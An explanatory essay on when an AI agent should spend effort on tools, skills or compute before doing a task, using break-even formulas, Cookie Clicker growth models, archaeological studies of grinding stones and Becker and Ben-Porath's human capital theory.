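# When an AI agent should invest in tools, skills or compute before doing a task

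## The choice between doing a task and first getting better at it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can start a task at once, or it can first spend effort on something that makes the work cheaper, faster or better. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 200 files to fit their contents and to check the results. The agent can open, rename and check the files one at a time. It can also write a script that does the renaming and checking, try it on a handful of files, and run it on the rest. Writing the script takes effort before any file is renamed, and whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how many files there are. The same reasoning applies to larger preparations, such as writing instructions for a report that recurs every week, or training a small model to take over routine requests.

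### The break-even count

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Providers usually charge by the token, so tokens are the common measure of an agent's costs. The direct cost, c₀, is what one task costs without prior investment. The setup cost, F, is what the agent spends once, up front, to acquire the script, including failed attempts. The running cost, c₁, is what one task costs after the script exists.

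For N tasks, working by hand costs N × c₀ and the script route costs F + N × c₁. The script is cheaper when F + N × c₁ < N × c₀, which rearranges to

N > F / (c₀ − c₁).

The right-hand side is the break-even count, the number of tasks at which the savings equal the setup cost. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agents that turn a recurring desktop task into a program.

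Suppose each file takes 2,000 tokens by hand and 100 with the script, and the script takes 60,000 tokens to write and test. The break-even count is 60,000 / 1,900, or about 31.6, so the script saves tokens overall if there are at least 32 files. For 200 files, the agent uses 80,000 tokens instead of 400,000. For 20 files, it would use 62,000 instead of 40,000, so it should do the job by hand.

If the script saves nothing per file, no number of files makes it worth writing. The break-even number must also be rounded up to a whole task. *ReproBridge* (2026) divides a setup cost of $5,026 by a saving of $409 a round and rounds the result, 12.29, up to 13. Each round is a pass through 36 research papers, so the threshold is 468 papers. The N in the formula covers only the reuse horizon, meaning the time or number of tasks over which the agent will still have a use for the script. Often nobody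 knows the horizon beforehand, which calls for different decision rules.

The formula treats the direct cost as constant, which is often wrong for agents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Efficient Agents* that each step's output becomes part of the next step's input and so adds to its cost. If every renamed file leaves 100 tokens in a record that the model rereads at each later file, renaming 200 files adds 1.99 million tokens of rereading, five times the original token count. An agent can avoid this by starting with an empty record for each file. If it doesn't, the case for writing the script is stronger than the simple formula suggests.

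### Fixing the unit of cost

The break-even point can also be measured in elapsed time. Suppose the script takes ten minutes to write, each file takes half a minute by hand, and the finished script runs almost instantly. The break-even point is then 20 files, compared with 31.6 when measured in tokens. With 25 files, the script saves time but uses more tokens than working by hand, so whether it is worth writing depends on which measure someone chooses.

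In real systems, too, the better choice can depend on whether one counts money or time. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Suh and colleagues' programs broke even after 26.8 runs in money and 16.9 in time when the underlying model was GPT-5.6 Terra. With the more expensive Claude Opus 5, they broke even sooner in money (11.2 runs) than in time (15.8). *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares two harnesses, the programs that feed a model its prompts and carry out its actions, for testing car touchscreens. With the same model, the general-purpose harness cost 1.9 to 10.7 times as much per task as the custom-built one but finished 3 to 57 seconds sooner. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives the example of majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This multiplies the cost, but takes hardly any longer than a single answer if the attempts run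 in parallel. Counting processor time or energy can produce still other rankings.

A break-even count needs a stated baseline as well as a stated unit. In *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), agents try out their tools in advance and record what each returns, a setup that uses 5.14 million tokens. The setup breaks even within 100 tasks when compared with one rival method of preparing, and by the 15th task when compared with another. Neither count applies to an agent that would otherwise not prepare at all.

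Money is usually the most convenient unit because it can also measure the cost of mistakes and waiting. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, processing a file costs 2 cents by hand and 0.1 cents with the script, and writing the script costs 60 cents. The break-even point is still 31.6 files, since the price of a token cancels out.

### Failure, quality and delay

The 60-cent figure holds only if the script works. Let p be the probability that an attempt to build it succeeds. If the agent tries once and goes back to renaming by hand after a failure, it pays F either way but gets the saving only with probability p, so the threshold rises to F / (p × (c₀ − c₁)). An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so the threshold is the same if every attempt costs the same. When p is 0.5, the threshold is 64 files instead of 32.

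Failed attempts, however, tend to cost more than successful ones, because an agent stops spending once it succeeds. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. A program counted as usable if it succeeded in at least 95 of 100 new layouts with no safety aborts. Seven of 20 attempts met this standard, at a median cost of $6.69. Dividing that median by the 35% success rate gives an estimate of about $19 per usable program, but the actual cost was $55 ($384 in total) because the failures cost $26 each on average.

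Their records also suggest that limiting repair rounds would help. Five of the seven usable programs needed no repair after the first draft, and the other two needed one and two rounds. Ten attempts went to three rounds or more, which accounted for about $308 of the $384 and produced no usable programs. A limit of two rounds would have lost no usable programs here, though that is easy to see afterwards, and longer repair may well be worthwhile on other tasks. In general, the setup cost depends partly on when the agent gives up.

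Quality enters through the price of a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put the full cost of a request in dollars: the money spent, plus the time taken multiplied by a price of latency, plus a price of error whenever the answer is wrong. With error rates e₀ by hand and e₁ with the script, and a price of error λ, the saving per task becomes

(c₀ − c₁) + λ × (e₀ − e₁).

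Suppose the agent misnames one file in 100 by hand, the script misnames three, and each wrong name costs 50 cents to find and fix. The script then saves 0.9 cents per file instead of 1.9, and the threshold rises from 32 files to 67. If a wrong name costs 95 cents or more, the script never pays for itself. If the two error rates were swapped and a wrong name still cost 50 cents, the script would pay for itself by the 21st file.

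For serious work, this term can be much larger than the others. Zellinger and Thomson suggest a price of error above $100 for medical note-taking. At $100 per error, a tool that makes one extra mistake in a thousand tasks adds 10 cents to the cost of each task, which is five times the cost of doing a file by hand in the example.

The way one counts mistakes can change which route makes more of them. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, Suh and colleagues found that an agent working step by step with GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 55.9% of single runs, while programs learned in advance succeeded in 53.6%. But the agent succeeded in all three runs on only 34.6% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for the programs. Someone who needs the same result every week should prefer the programs on quality alone. On much longer tasks, the programs did worse even by this stricter count, fully completing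 16.8% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.4% for the agent.

Delay can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which result someone is waiting for. Suppose waiting costs 6 cents a minute. If a colleague needs the first renamed file before she can continue, spending ten minutes writing the script adds 60 cents to the setup cost and doubles the threshold to 64 files. If she can't continue until all the files are renamed, the script also saves half a minute of waiting per file, worth 3 cents. Dividing the $1.20 setup cost by the total saving of 4.9 cents per file gives a threshold of 25 files.

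An agent that can do two things at once can start on the task while it builds the tool. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose agents build specialised software for training and running AI models, proposes that a general-purpose program serve users while the specialised one is being built. For one type of program, the median build took 14.7 agent-hours and cost $177. Users don't have to wait, but the tasks that the general program handles in the meantime don't count towards recovering the time and money spent on the specialised one. In the file example, a second copy of the agent would rename 20 files by hand while the first wrote the script, so the job would need at least 52 files, rather than 32, to justify writing the script.

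A 50% chance of failure, the script's higher error rate at 50 cents a mistake, and a colleague waiting for the first file each roughly double the break-even count. Because these effects multiply, together they raise it from 32 files to 267, so the agent with 200 files should rename them by hand. None of the three assumptions is extreme, so a break-even count that leaves them out can be far too low. The setup cost is also an estimate, because the number of tokens needed to write a script depends on the model and the difficulty of the task (*AllocBench*, 2026).

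### Tools, skills and compute

An agent can invest in a tool, a skill or compute. A tool is a program the agent can reuse on later tasks. A skill improves later work and is either a stored procedure, in words or code, or a change to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Compute is processor time.

The line between tools and skills is blurred, and the literature often uses "skill" for both. *Phronix* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the step needs judgment. In one of its cases, a program would install only with a certain flag, which was always the same on that system, so the fix became a tool. Deciding which of a program's functions were worth annotating remained a skill because it required judgment.

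Whether an improvement is stored as a program, a skill in words or a change to weights affects who can reuse it. A program does the same thing whoever starts it. Bai and colleagues ran three of their finished robot programs on new layouts with no model involved and got 148 successes in 150; with a cheap model from a different company choosing the steps, they got 147. A skill in words can also pass to another model, but that model has to interpret it. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) argues from deployment records that reliability depends on the skill and its executor together. A change to weights is the least portable, because it stays inside the model that received it.

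Tools, written advice and changes to a model's weights also lose value in different ways. A tool can become useless as soon as the file format or web page it depends on changes. Written advice usually survives small changes of that kind because the model reading it can adapt. A change to weights lasts until a better model replaces the one that was changed, which in recent years has not taken long.

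Tools and skills both add ongoing overhead that the simple formula leaves out. Many systems send the model a description of every tool with every request so that the agent knows what tools it has. In *Phronix*, these descriptions reached about 95,000 tokens at roughly 1,150 tools, or some 83 tokens each. At that rate, a renaming script adds 83,000 tokens over the next thousand requests, even if none of them involves a file. That is more tokens than it took to write the script. *Phronix* avoids most of this overhead by putting large collections of tools behind a single pair of lookup tools. Skills can also make an agent do more work than the task needs. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes much of the overhead from skills to excessive checking and needlessly heavy implementation.

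Compute is the most widely reusable of the three before the agent uses it, since a spare processor can serve nearly any task or user. Afterward, only what the agent made with it remains. *TRACER* (2026) works through an example in which $2,800 of training shortens the text an agent carries through each session, saving 11.7 cents per session. At 1,000 sessions a day, the training would pay for itself in 24 days. At ten a day, it would take six and a half years, and few models stay in service that long. These estimates leave out the work of integrating and maintaining the system.

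### Making, buying and renting

Economics has an older theory that sounds like this one. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production, because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making it on the open market. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, added that the choice between the two depends crucially on asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to put it to another use. If the assets are general, a simple contract is enough because buyer and supplier can easily end the relationship. Each side depends on the other when the assets are special to their relationship, and common ownership then becomes more attractive as costly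 disputes become more likely.

The break-even count is about whether to have a thing at all before starting work, whereas make-or-buy theory is about who should produce it. A castaway alone on an island has nobody to buy a net from, but he still has to decide whether to spend a day making one before he fishes.

Some agents can also buy or rent a capability instead of working by hand or building a tool. This usually costs less to set up than building, because the vendor spreads the cost of development over many customers, but more to run. Suppose a renaming service takes 10 cents' worth of effort to connect and charges half a cent per file. With the first set of figures, the agent should work by hand for up to six files, rent for seven to about 125, and write its own script for more than that.

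A fair comparison includes more costs than these. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, count integration, administration and vendor lock-in as costs of buying, and verification, migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure as costs of building. Maintenance is the easiest to forget. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a long-standing rule of thumb that 60 to 80% of the lifetime cost of business software comes after initial development. The rule predates coding agents, which may make upkeep cheaper too. But if it still roughly holds, an agent that halves the cost of initial development cuts the lifetime cost by only 10 to 20%.

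## How the size of the goal sets the amount of investment

An agent can use the break-even count to decide whether a given script is worth writing. Usually, it can also choose how much to prepare. It can write a rough script in a few minutes, or spend hours on one that handles odd cases and checks its own output. If the agent knows the goal size, meaning the total work ahead, it can calculate the best amount of preparation. Larger goals justify more preparation, but how much more depends on how quickly its benefits diminish and on whether early preparation speeds up later preparation.

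### A smooth model of preparation

Suppose an agent has n tasks, each of which costs c₀ by hand. If it first invests an amount I, the cost of each task falls to c₀ / (1 + I/s). Here s is the investment that halves the cost of a task. Investing 2s cuts the cost to a third and 3s to a quarter, so each further s saves less than the one before. The total cost is

I + n × c₀ / (1 + I/s).

The agent should keep investing as long as another unit of investment saves more than one unit of work. Differentiating the second term gives the saving from another unit as (n × c₀ / s) / (1 + I/s)². Setting this equal to 1 and solving for I gives

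I = √(n × c₀ × s) − s.

If n × c₀ is no larger than s, even the first unit of investment saves no more than it uses, so the agent should invest nothing.

Let c₀ be 1 and s be 25. With 25 tasks, the best investment is zero. With 100 tasks it is 25, which halves the cost of each task and cuts the total from 100 to 75. With 2,500 tasks it is 225, which cuts the cost of each task to a tenth and the total from 2,500 to 475. For large goals, quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubles the best investment.

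Total effort is lowest when the work itself takes exactly s more effort than the preparation. An agent with a very large goal should therefore spend nearly half its total effort on preparation. The share is a third for 100 tasks and 47% for 2,500. The agent doesn't have to find the ideal amount exactly, since with 2,500 tasks, investing half or twice that amount raises total effort by only about a fifth.

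The blog Shape of Code covers a related case in which time is fixed and output varies. A developer has D days, and investing some of them multiplies productivity by r times the number of days invested. Output is greatest when the developer invests half the days, and no investment is worthwhile if r is below 4/D. With 40 days and an r of 0.2, 20 days of preparation make the other 20 four times as productive, for 80 days' worth of work. Doubling the available time doubles the best investment and quadruples the output, so investment grows with the square root of output, as in the smooth model.

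### When one investment helps pay for the next

In the smooth model, the agent does all its preparation at its original pace. But some investments speed up later ones, as when a business uses the earnings from one machine to buy another. *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) analyses this kind of growth in the online game of that name. The player produces cookies at a rate G and can buy items, each of which costs y cookies and adds x to the rate. The player wants to have M unspent cookies as soon as possible.

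A player who buys nothing more will finish in M/G. A player who buys one more item and then waits needs y/G to save up for it and M/(G + x) afterwards. Buying is at least as fast when

y/G + M/(G + x) ≤ M/G.

Multiplying through by G × (G + x) and cancelling leaves y × (G + x) ≤ M × x, or

M/y ≥ 1 + G/x.

So the player should buy whenever this inequality holds. They should buy only then, because a purchase that loses time by itself can't save time as part of a series. If the inequality fails now, it also fails for every later purchase, because each item raises G and items never get cheaper. The last item in any series therefore takes more time than it saves, and the player should leave it out. The same argument then removes the item before it, and so on until none are left.

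A player who intends to buy an item next should buy it as soon as they have enough cookies. If they wait for a time t first, they end up with the same item but x × t fewer cookies than if they had bought it at once and then waited. The fastest plan therefore starts with a buying phase, in which the player buys each item as soon as they have enough cookies, and then moves to a waiting phase, in which they buy nothing until they have M cookies.

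Suppose an item costs 10 and adds 1 to the player's rate, which starts at 1. With a goal of 15, M/y is 1.5, which is less than 1 + G/x = 2, so the player should buy nothing and finish after 15 time units. Buying one item would increase this to 17.5. With a goal of 105, buying saves time until the rate reaches 10, so the player buys nine items and finishes after about 39 time units instead of 105. With a goal of 1,005, the player buys 99 items and finishes after about 62 time units instead of 1,005.

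The buying phase takes up most of this time. With the goal of 1,005, it lasts 52 of the 62 time units, and the player never has more than 10 cookies during it. Someone who measured progress by counting cookies would think the plan was failing until shortly before it succeeded. The waiting phase lasts about 10 time units for both larger goals, because the player with ten times the goal has also built ten times the production.

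### Three ways investment can grow with the goal

When prices are fixed, the number of items to buy grows in proportion to the goal. In the actual game, each copy of an item costs 15% more than the last. With rising prices, as Demaine and colleagues show, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the goal, so each tenfold increase in the goal adds a similar number of items. Applying their buying rule to the same item, with and without the price rise, gives these results:

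| Goal | Items bought, fixed price | Cookies spent on items | Total time | Items bought, price rising 15% | Cookies spent on items | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 9 | 90 | 39 | 5 | 67 | 45 |
| 1,005 | 99 | 990 | 62 | 14 | 405 | 127 |
| 10,005 | 999 | 9,990 | 85 | 26 | 2,457 | 526 |

The number of items the player buys grows logarithmically with the goal, but spending on them grows much faster. When prices rise, each tenfold increase in the goal in the table raises spending about sixfold, because the later items are so expensive. The player's investment therefore grows much more slowly when measured by production capacity than when measured by total spending.

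Demaine and colleagues approximate the number of items as the logarithm of M/y, with the factor by which the price increases (1.15 here) as the base. This gives 33 items for the goal of 1,005, more than twice the correct figure of 14. They drop a term they describe as fairly small in most reasonable cases, but it isn't small here. The term matters less as the goal grows, so the approximation is better for showing how the number of items grows with the goal than for calculating the number in a particular game.

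Investment grows in proportion to the goal in the fixed-price game but only with the goal's square root in the smooth model, because earlier items in the game let the player acquire later ones faster. In both, productivity rises by the same amount with each unit of investment. If each item instead took 10 time units to acquire, however many the player already had, the game would match the smooth model with s equal to 10. A player with a goal of 1,005 would then buy nine items instead of 99 and take 190.5 time units instead of 62.

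An agent's investments can resemble either case. A script that renames files doesn't make the next script easier to write, so the square root is the better guide. A general tool for writing and testing code helps build other tools, as does extra processor time. Investment in these could grow almost in proportion to the goal until prices start to rise. Demaine and colleagues associate fixed prices with ample supply and rising prices with limited supply.

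The square root also depends on how quickly preparation is assumed to reduce the cost of a task. If it took an investment of 3s to halve the cost and a total of 15s to halve it again, the best investment would grow with the two-thirds power of the number of tasks, which is faster than the square root. If every further investment of a fixed size halved the cost again, the best investment would grow only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, because there would soon be little cost left to remove.

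### Choosing among several kinds of investment

With one kind of item, the player only has to decide when to stop. With several, they also have to decide what to buy and in what order. Suppose a player is going to buy two different items, one straight after the other. Demaine and colleagues show that it is faster to start with the one that has the lower "efficiency score", defined as

y/x + y/G.

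The term y/x is how long the item takes to earn back its price, and y/G is how long the player takes to save up for it. When production is slow, saving up takes so long that cheap items should come first even if they are poor value. As production grows, value for money matters more.

Many players buy whichever item adds the most production per cookie, which can be a very slow way to reach the goal. In one example, the goal is 10,000 cookies, one item costs 10 and adds 1 to the production rate, and another costs 9,999 and adds 10,000. Each item's price doubles with every purchase. The expensive item adds far more production per cookie, but saving up for it takes 9,999 time units, almost as long as reaching the goal without buying anything. Buying seven of the cheap items instead cuts the total time to about 1,480.

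The efficiency score doesn't always lead to the fastest plan either. In a fixed-price example with a goal of 60,000, one item costs 72 and adds 10 to production, while another costs 700 and adds 100. A player who follows the score switches from the cheap item to the expensive one when production reaches 3,140, but in the fastest plan the switch comes at 1,611. The score gives the right order for two items that the player will buy anyway, but here the player finishes sooner by skipping many of the cheap ones.

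One way to find the fastest plan is to list every possible combination of items and work backwards from the largest, recording the quickest finish from each. This soon becomes impractical as the number of kinds of item grows. With ten kinds and up to 30 copies of each, there are about 800 trillion combinations.

Demaine and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard for some versions of the game, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In one version, the problem is to decide whether the player can reach a certain rate of production by a deadline. A method that always decided this quickly could also be used to tell quickly whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

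In the list 3, 5, 8, each number becomes the price of an item that the player can buy only once and that adds a tiny amount of production in proportion to its price. To reach the required production, the player must buy at least 8 cookies' worth of items within 8 time units, half the sum of the list. The player can buy either the 8 or both the 3 and the 5. For the list 3, 5, 6, the player needs at least 7 cookies' worth within 7 time units. No combination costs exactly 7. The cheapest one that adds enough costs 8, and the player can't pay for it in time because the items add so little production along the way. With a long list of large numbers, it can be very hard to find out whether the list splits into two groups with equal sums.

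They proved similar results for a player who starts with some cookies, and for a game in which income arrives at regular intervals instead of continuously. They conjectured that the problem is NP-hard for the basic game with rising prices, where the player starts with nothing and aims for M cookies.

For that basic game, a simple rule provably works well when the goal, M, is large. The player always buys the item with the lowest efficiency score until no item is worth buying. The time this takes, divided by the shortest possible time, is at most 1 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/log M. The player may choose badly at first, but only for a period whose length doesn't depend on the goal. After that, the purchases match the best plan until near the end, when any remaining mistakes are small compared with the total time. The extra term shrinks slowly, halving when the goal grows from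 a thousand to a million, and its size also depends on the items on offer.

An agent deciding between tools, skills and compute could use the same score: the time each takes to acquire plus the time it then takes to make up for what was spent on it. But in the game, the benefits of different items add up, and the guarantee doesn't cover cases where they don't. For example, two scripts that speed up the same task may be worth little more than one, and a faster processor may be useless without a program that can run on it.

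### How long to spend making a stone tool

Archaeologists have used similar models to study how much work hunter-gatherers put into their tools. In *The effect of handling time on subsistence technology*, Bright, Ugan and Hunsaker (2002) assumed that most tools reduce handling time, the time needed to catch or process food once someone has found it. Their model predicts how much time a person should invest in a tool. Preliminary data from the Great Basin in the western United States fitted its general predictions. Ugan, Bright and Rogers developed the approach further in 2003.

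In 2006, Bettinger, Winterhalder and McElreath proposed a version that needs less data. Instead of estimating a full curve of costs and benefits, a researcher compares individual tools. Suppose a tool takes m₂ hours to make and produces food at a rate f₂, while a cheaper alternative takes m₁ hours and produces food at a rate f₁. With v hours of use, the more expensive tool gives a better return on all the time spent if

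f₂ / (m₂ + v) > f₁ / (m₁ + v).

Researchers first applied models of this kind to equipment for getting food, for example by comparing nets with spears or hooks for fishing, and bows with atlatls (spear-throwers) for hunting. Buonasera (2015), in *Modeling the costs and benefits of manufacturing expedient milling tools*, tested the 2006 version on stone slabs used to grind seeds. Archaeologists had often assumed that mobile groups left these slabs unshaped and that wear made the hollows in them. Volunteers ground Indian ricegrass seeds on several sandstone slabs for two hours each. They produced 27 grams of fine flour an hour on a flat, unshaped slab and 64 grams on one with a shallow basin of about the same area.

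Pecking out that basin in sandstone would take about 2.2 hours, and the user would save that much time after 1.6 hours of grinding on the finished slab. By then the user would have about 102 grams of flour, less than the 146 grams that Buonasera estimates one person might need in a day. Granite is harder to shape, so the same basin would take about 6.5 hours to make, and the user would have to grind for 4.7 hours to save that much time. At the same grinding rate, those 4.7 hours would produce about 300 grams of flour, or two days' supply for one person. Even a group that stayed only a few days could therefore save time by shaping its slabs.

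Buonasera's results also allow a rough test of the smooth model. On the four shaped slabs, flour production rose almost linearly with the area of the basin, and she estimates that the time needed to make the basin does too. The smooth model assumes this, with s equal to about 1.7 hours for someone enlarging a sandstone basin of 200 square centimetres. If they need 438 grams of flour, a day's supply for three adults, they should spend about 1.9 hours enlarging it. If they need ten days' supply, they should spend about 9.6 hours, five times as long. The second basin would be twice the size of any that Buonasera tested, so the calculation assumes that the linear trend continues.

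The experiment was small, and its volunteers were beginners. Buonasera assumed that granite grinds as well as sandstone, and didn't count the time needed to find the stone and make the tools for shaping it. Archaeological evidence supports the result, however. She cites a study of the eastern Mimbres region of New Mexico in which 93% of grinding slabs were unshaped at rock shelters that people used only by chance, compared with 53% at sites they used regularly. Baka, Louderback and colleagues (2024) found that the occupants of a shelter in southern Utah invested more in grinding tools as they ate more plants that took a lot of work for little food. They also seem to have stayed there longer, which would have given them more time to recoup the work of making a better tool.

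Stevens and McElreath (2015), in *When are two tools better than one?*, also accounted for wear and the chance of reusing a tool. They compared two sets of equipment from prehistoric California. One was a basin-shaped slab that took about 95 hours to make and could process both seeds and acorns. The other was a mortar for acorns, which took 189 hours, and a flat slab for seeds, which took 20. The basin took far longer to make than Buonasera's because it had about 20 times the volume and Stevens and McElreath assumed slower carving.

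With a 95% chance of further use after each working day, the single slab was always better. With a 99% chance, which raises the expected number of days of use from 20 to 100, the mortar and flat slab were better once acorns made up about half the work or more. The result also depends on a guess. The authors assumed that the basin slab processed acorns 10% slower than the mortar, because nobody had measured how well it did. They suggest that mortars became common in California as people moved around less, or in more regular patterns, and could be surer of using them again.

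A larger goal can also justify more kinds of tool. Santa Fe Institute's *In search of the optimal toolkit* describes a model by Marcus Hamilton and colleagues in which a society weighs the usefulness of a more varied toolkit against the effort of developing it. As the toolkit grows, each tool solves a narrower range of problems. A sharp stick, for example, has more uses than a harpoon and takes much less work to make.

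### Uncertainty, rivals and harm to others

In the smooth model and in Cookie Clicker, the amount of work is known in advance and nothing interrupts it. An agent that is wrong about either can end up worse off than if it had not invested. In the smooth model, an agent that prepares for 2,500 tasks and then gets only 100 uses 235 units on a job that would have taken 100 by hand. In Cookie Clicker, if the game ends unexpectedly after 50 time units, a player aiming for 1,005 cookies has fewer than 10, while a player who bought nothing has 50.

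Uncertainty can also justify keeping more than one tool. *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* draws on 140 radiocarbon dates from well-preserved weapons. The bow appeared in the north and south of the region at about the same time. In the south it quickly replaced the atlatl almost completely, but in the north people used both for more than a thousand years. The study attributes this to greater ecological risk in the north, where a variety of weapons offered some protection. A model that compares only average returns would leave out that benefit, although it could explain why people kept a tool that required little investment for occasional use.

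Neither model includes rivals. If several players want the same items, their purchases may push up the price for everyone. Competition can also make a smaller, earlier result worth more than a larger, later one. Suppose two players start the fixed-price game together, and the first to have 105 cookies wins a prize. A player who plans for 105 wins at time 39, while one who plans for 1,005 doesn't have 105 cookies until about time 53, despite having built up ten times the production by then.

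Finally, the models include only the investor's own costs. An agent that trains a model on a shared computer may delay other people's work, but its setup cost doesn't include that delay. Suppose each unit of investment imposes three units of cost on other people. In the smooth model with 2,500 tasks, an investment of 100 minimises everyone's total cost, but an agent that counts only its own costs would invest 225. This difference matters for any argument that applies these models to AI systems that seek resources.

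## What human capital theory says about learning before working

A person can also start work at once or first spend time getting better at it. Economists call the skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings human capital. Their theory of when to acquire it accounts for how long the benefits take to arrive, which the models above mostly ignore. It also covers cases where one party pays for training and another benefits.

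### Training as an investment

Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, counts the earnings a person gives up while training as part of its cost, along with any fees. Suppose the total cost is C, and the training raises earnings by k a year for n years. The internal rate of return is the interest rate r at which those extra earnings are worth exactly C today:

C = (k / r) × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

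Training is a good investment if this rate is higher than the return the person could get elsewhere.

Suppose a worker gives up $10,000 of pay this year to train and then earns $2,000 more in each of the next ten years. The internal rate of return is 15.1%. If she could earn 5% on other investments, the extra pay is worth $15,443 today, so training leaves her $5,443 better off. If she has to borrow at 20%, the extra pay is worth only $8,385, and she shouldn't train.

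The simple break-even formula gives five years for this example, whatever the interest rate. With exactly five years of work left, the rate of return is zero. It rises to 15.1% with ten years left, but only to about 20% with forty.

Even a person with an endless career would have a reason to train early. In one of Becker's examples, $100 of training adds $10 a year to earnings forever, so the rate of return is 10% at any age. With interest at 5%, training at 18 brings a net gain of $100. Waiting five years cuts the value of that gain, as seen from age 18, to $78, and waiting ten years cuts it to $61. (Becker puts the last figure below $50, which is an arithmetic slip.)

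Becker also argues that a larger market encourages people to invest more in their skills, because a specialist can spend more time using them. For an AI agent, a larger goal plays the same role. Becker finds the principle in a children's book about working elephants, whose training took about ten years and cost nearly $5,000. According to the book, this was reasonable because the animals usually live for more than 60 years.

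### How much to learn, and when to stop

Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, worked out how a person should divide a whole career between learning and earning. The person has a stock of skill, K, and could earn a₀ × K a year by working full time. They spend a fraction s of their time learning instead, and may also buy inputs, D, such as tuition. The amount of new skill they produce is

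Q = β₀ × (s × K)^β₁ × D^β₂.

Here β₀ measures how good the person is at learning. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling both the effort and the purchases less than doubles the new skill. Existing skill also wears away at a rate δ, which makes the overall change in skill

dK/dt = Q − δ × K.

The person chooses s and D to maximise the present value of earnings, after paying for D, until retirement at time T. Once the person has started earning, an extra unit of skill at time t is worth

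P = (a₀ / (r + δ)) × (1 − e^(−(r + δ) × (T − t))).

The faster someone tries to learn, the more each further unit of skill costs. They should learn at the rate where that cost equals P. As retirement approaches, they have less time to use new skill, so P falls and they learn less. At T, P is zero and learning stops. Young people have the most to gain from learning, and they give up little pay because they have little skill to sell. The best plan can therefore begin with full-time learning, then combine work with gradually less learning.

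The interest rate and the rate of decay affect P only through their sum. A skill that decays by 10% a year when interest is 5% is worth the same as a permanent skill when interest is 15%. For a unit of skill that earns $1 a year, the formula gives these values:

| Years until retirement | Interest plus decay of 5% | Interest plus decay of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $17.29 | $6.65 |
| 10 | $7.87 | $5.18 |
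| 1 | $0.98 | $0.93 |

The higher discount rate removes more than 60% of the value when 40 years are left but only about 5% when one year is left, so discounting matters most for the longest plans.

It also limits how long someone should study before starting work. García and Heckman (2023), in *Human Capital Accumulation and Earnings Dynamics over the Life Cycle*, consider a person who never retires, whose skill never decays and who buys no inputs. If that person starts with little enough skill to make full-time learning worthwhile, it should last for

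β₁ / ((1 − β₁) × r) − K₀^(1 − β₁) / (β₀ × (1 − β₁))

years, where K₀ is the skill they start with. With β₁ = 0.5, β₀ = 3 and K₀ = 1, this is 24.3 years when interest is 4% and 16 years when it is 6%. Someone who starts with more skill should study for less time, while someone who learns faster should study for longer. A newer AI model often has both advantages, so the formula alone doesn't show whether it should prepare more or less than an older one.

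Learning and work overlap in Ben-Porath's main model because learning faster costs more per unit of skill. When he instead holds that cost constant, the person should learn full time until a certain date and then work full time, like a Cookie Clicker player who buys items first and then waits. Suppose full-time learning raises skill by 10% a year. With no interest, the person should switch to work when ten years remain. The waiting phase in the fixed-price game also lasted about ten time units, because each item took ten to earn back its price. With 5% interest, the switch should come when 13.9 years remain, and with 10% interest or more, the person should never start learning.

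### Who pays for training

Becker argues that whether workers or employers pay for on-the-job training depends on where else the training is useful. General training raises a worker's productivity equally in many firms. In a competitive labour market, other firms will offer the trained worker a wage that reflects the whole increase, so an employer that paid for the training would get nothing back. Workers therefore pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

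Specific training raises productivity only in the firm that provides it. Whoever pays for the training, firm or worker, loses the investment if the other ends the employment. Becker concludes that they will usually share both the cost and the return, which gives each a reason to continue the employment.

He puts both cases into one formula. If a trainee could produce goods worth M this year without training, the training costs C, and the firm collects a fraction f of the return, the trainee's wage is

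M − (1 − f) × C.

Suppose M is $40,000 and C is $10,000. If the training is completely general, the firm collects none of the return, so the wage is $30,000. If the training is specific and the firm and the worker split the return equally, the wage is $35,000.

Becker's main example of an employer that breaks this rule is the US military, which paid for general training and then paid trained staff less than civilian employers did. Recruits signed up readily for skilled jobs, but those whose skills were most useful in civilian work were the least likely to re-enlist. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots at the time had received much of their training in the armed forces.

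### Learning by doing the work

In the break-even formula, working by hand never reduces the effort of later work, but people often improve with practice. Ferguson's *Learning by Doing* (1969) describes T. P. Wright's 1936 finding that the labour needed to build the nth aircraft body of a given type was proportional to n^(−1/3), so the eighth took half as much labour as the first and the thousandth took a tenth. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per worker rose by an average of 2% a year for 15 years, or about 35% in total, without new investment.

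*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) brought learning from work into the theory of economic growth. When people learn by working, they don't have to stop earning to improve. Ben-Porath acknowledged that his division of time loses its meaning in such cases. People then choose among jobs that offer different mixes of pay and learning. Becker adds that the learning still has a cost, because workers compete for jobs that teach them something, which lowers the starting pay.

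Learning by doing makes preparation less valuable. In the file-renaming example, suppose the number of tokens needed to rename each file by hand falls along Wright's curve after the first file. The script then breaks even at 123 files instead of 32. With 200 files, it saves about 21,000 tokens instead of 320,000.

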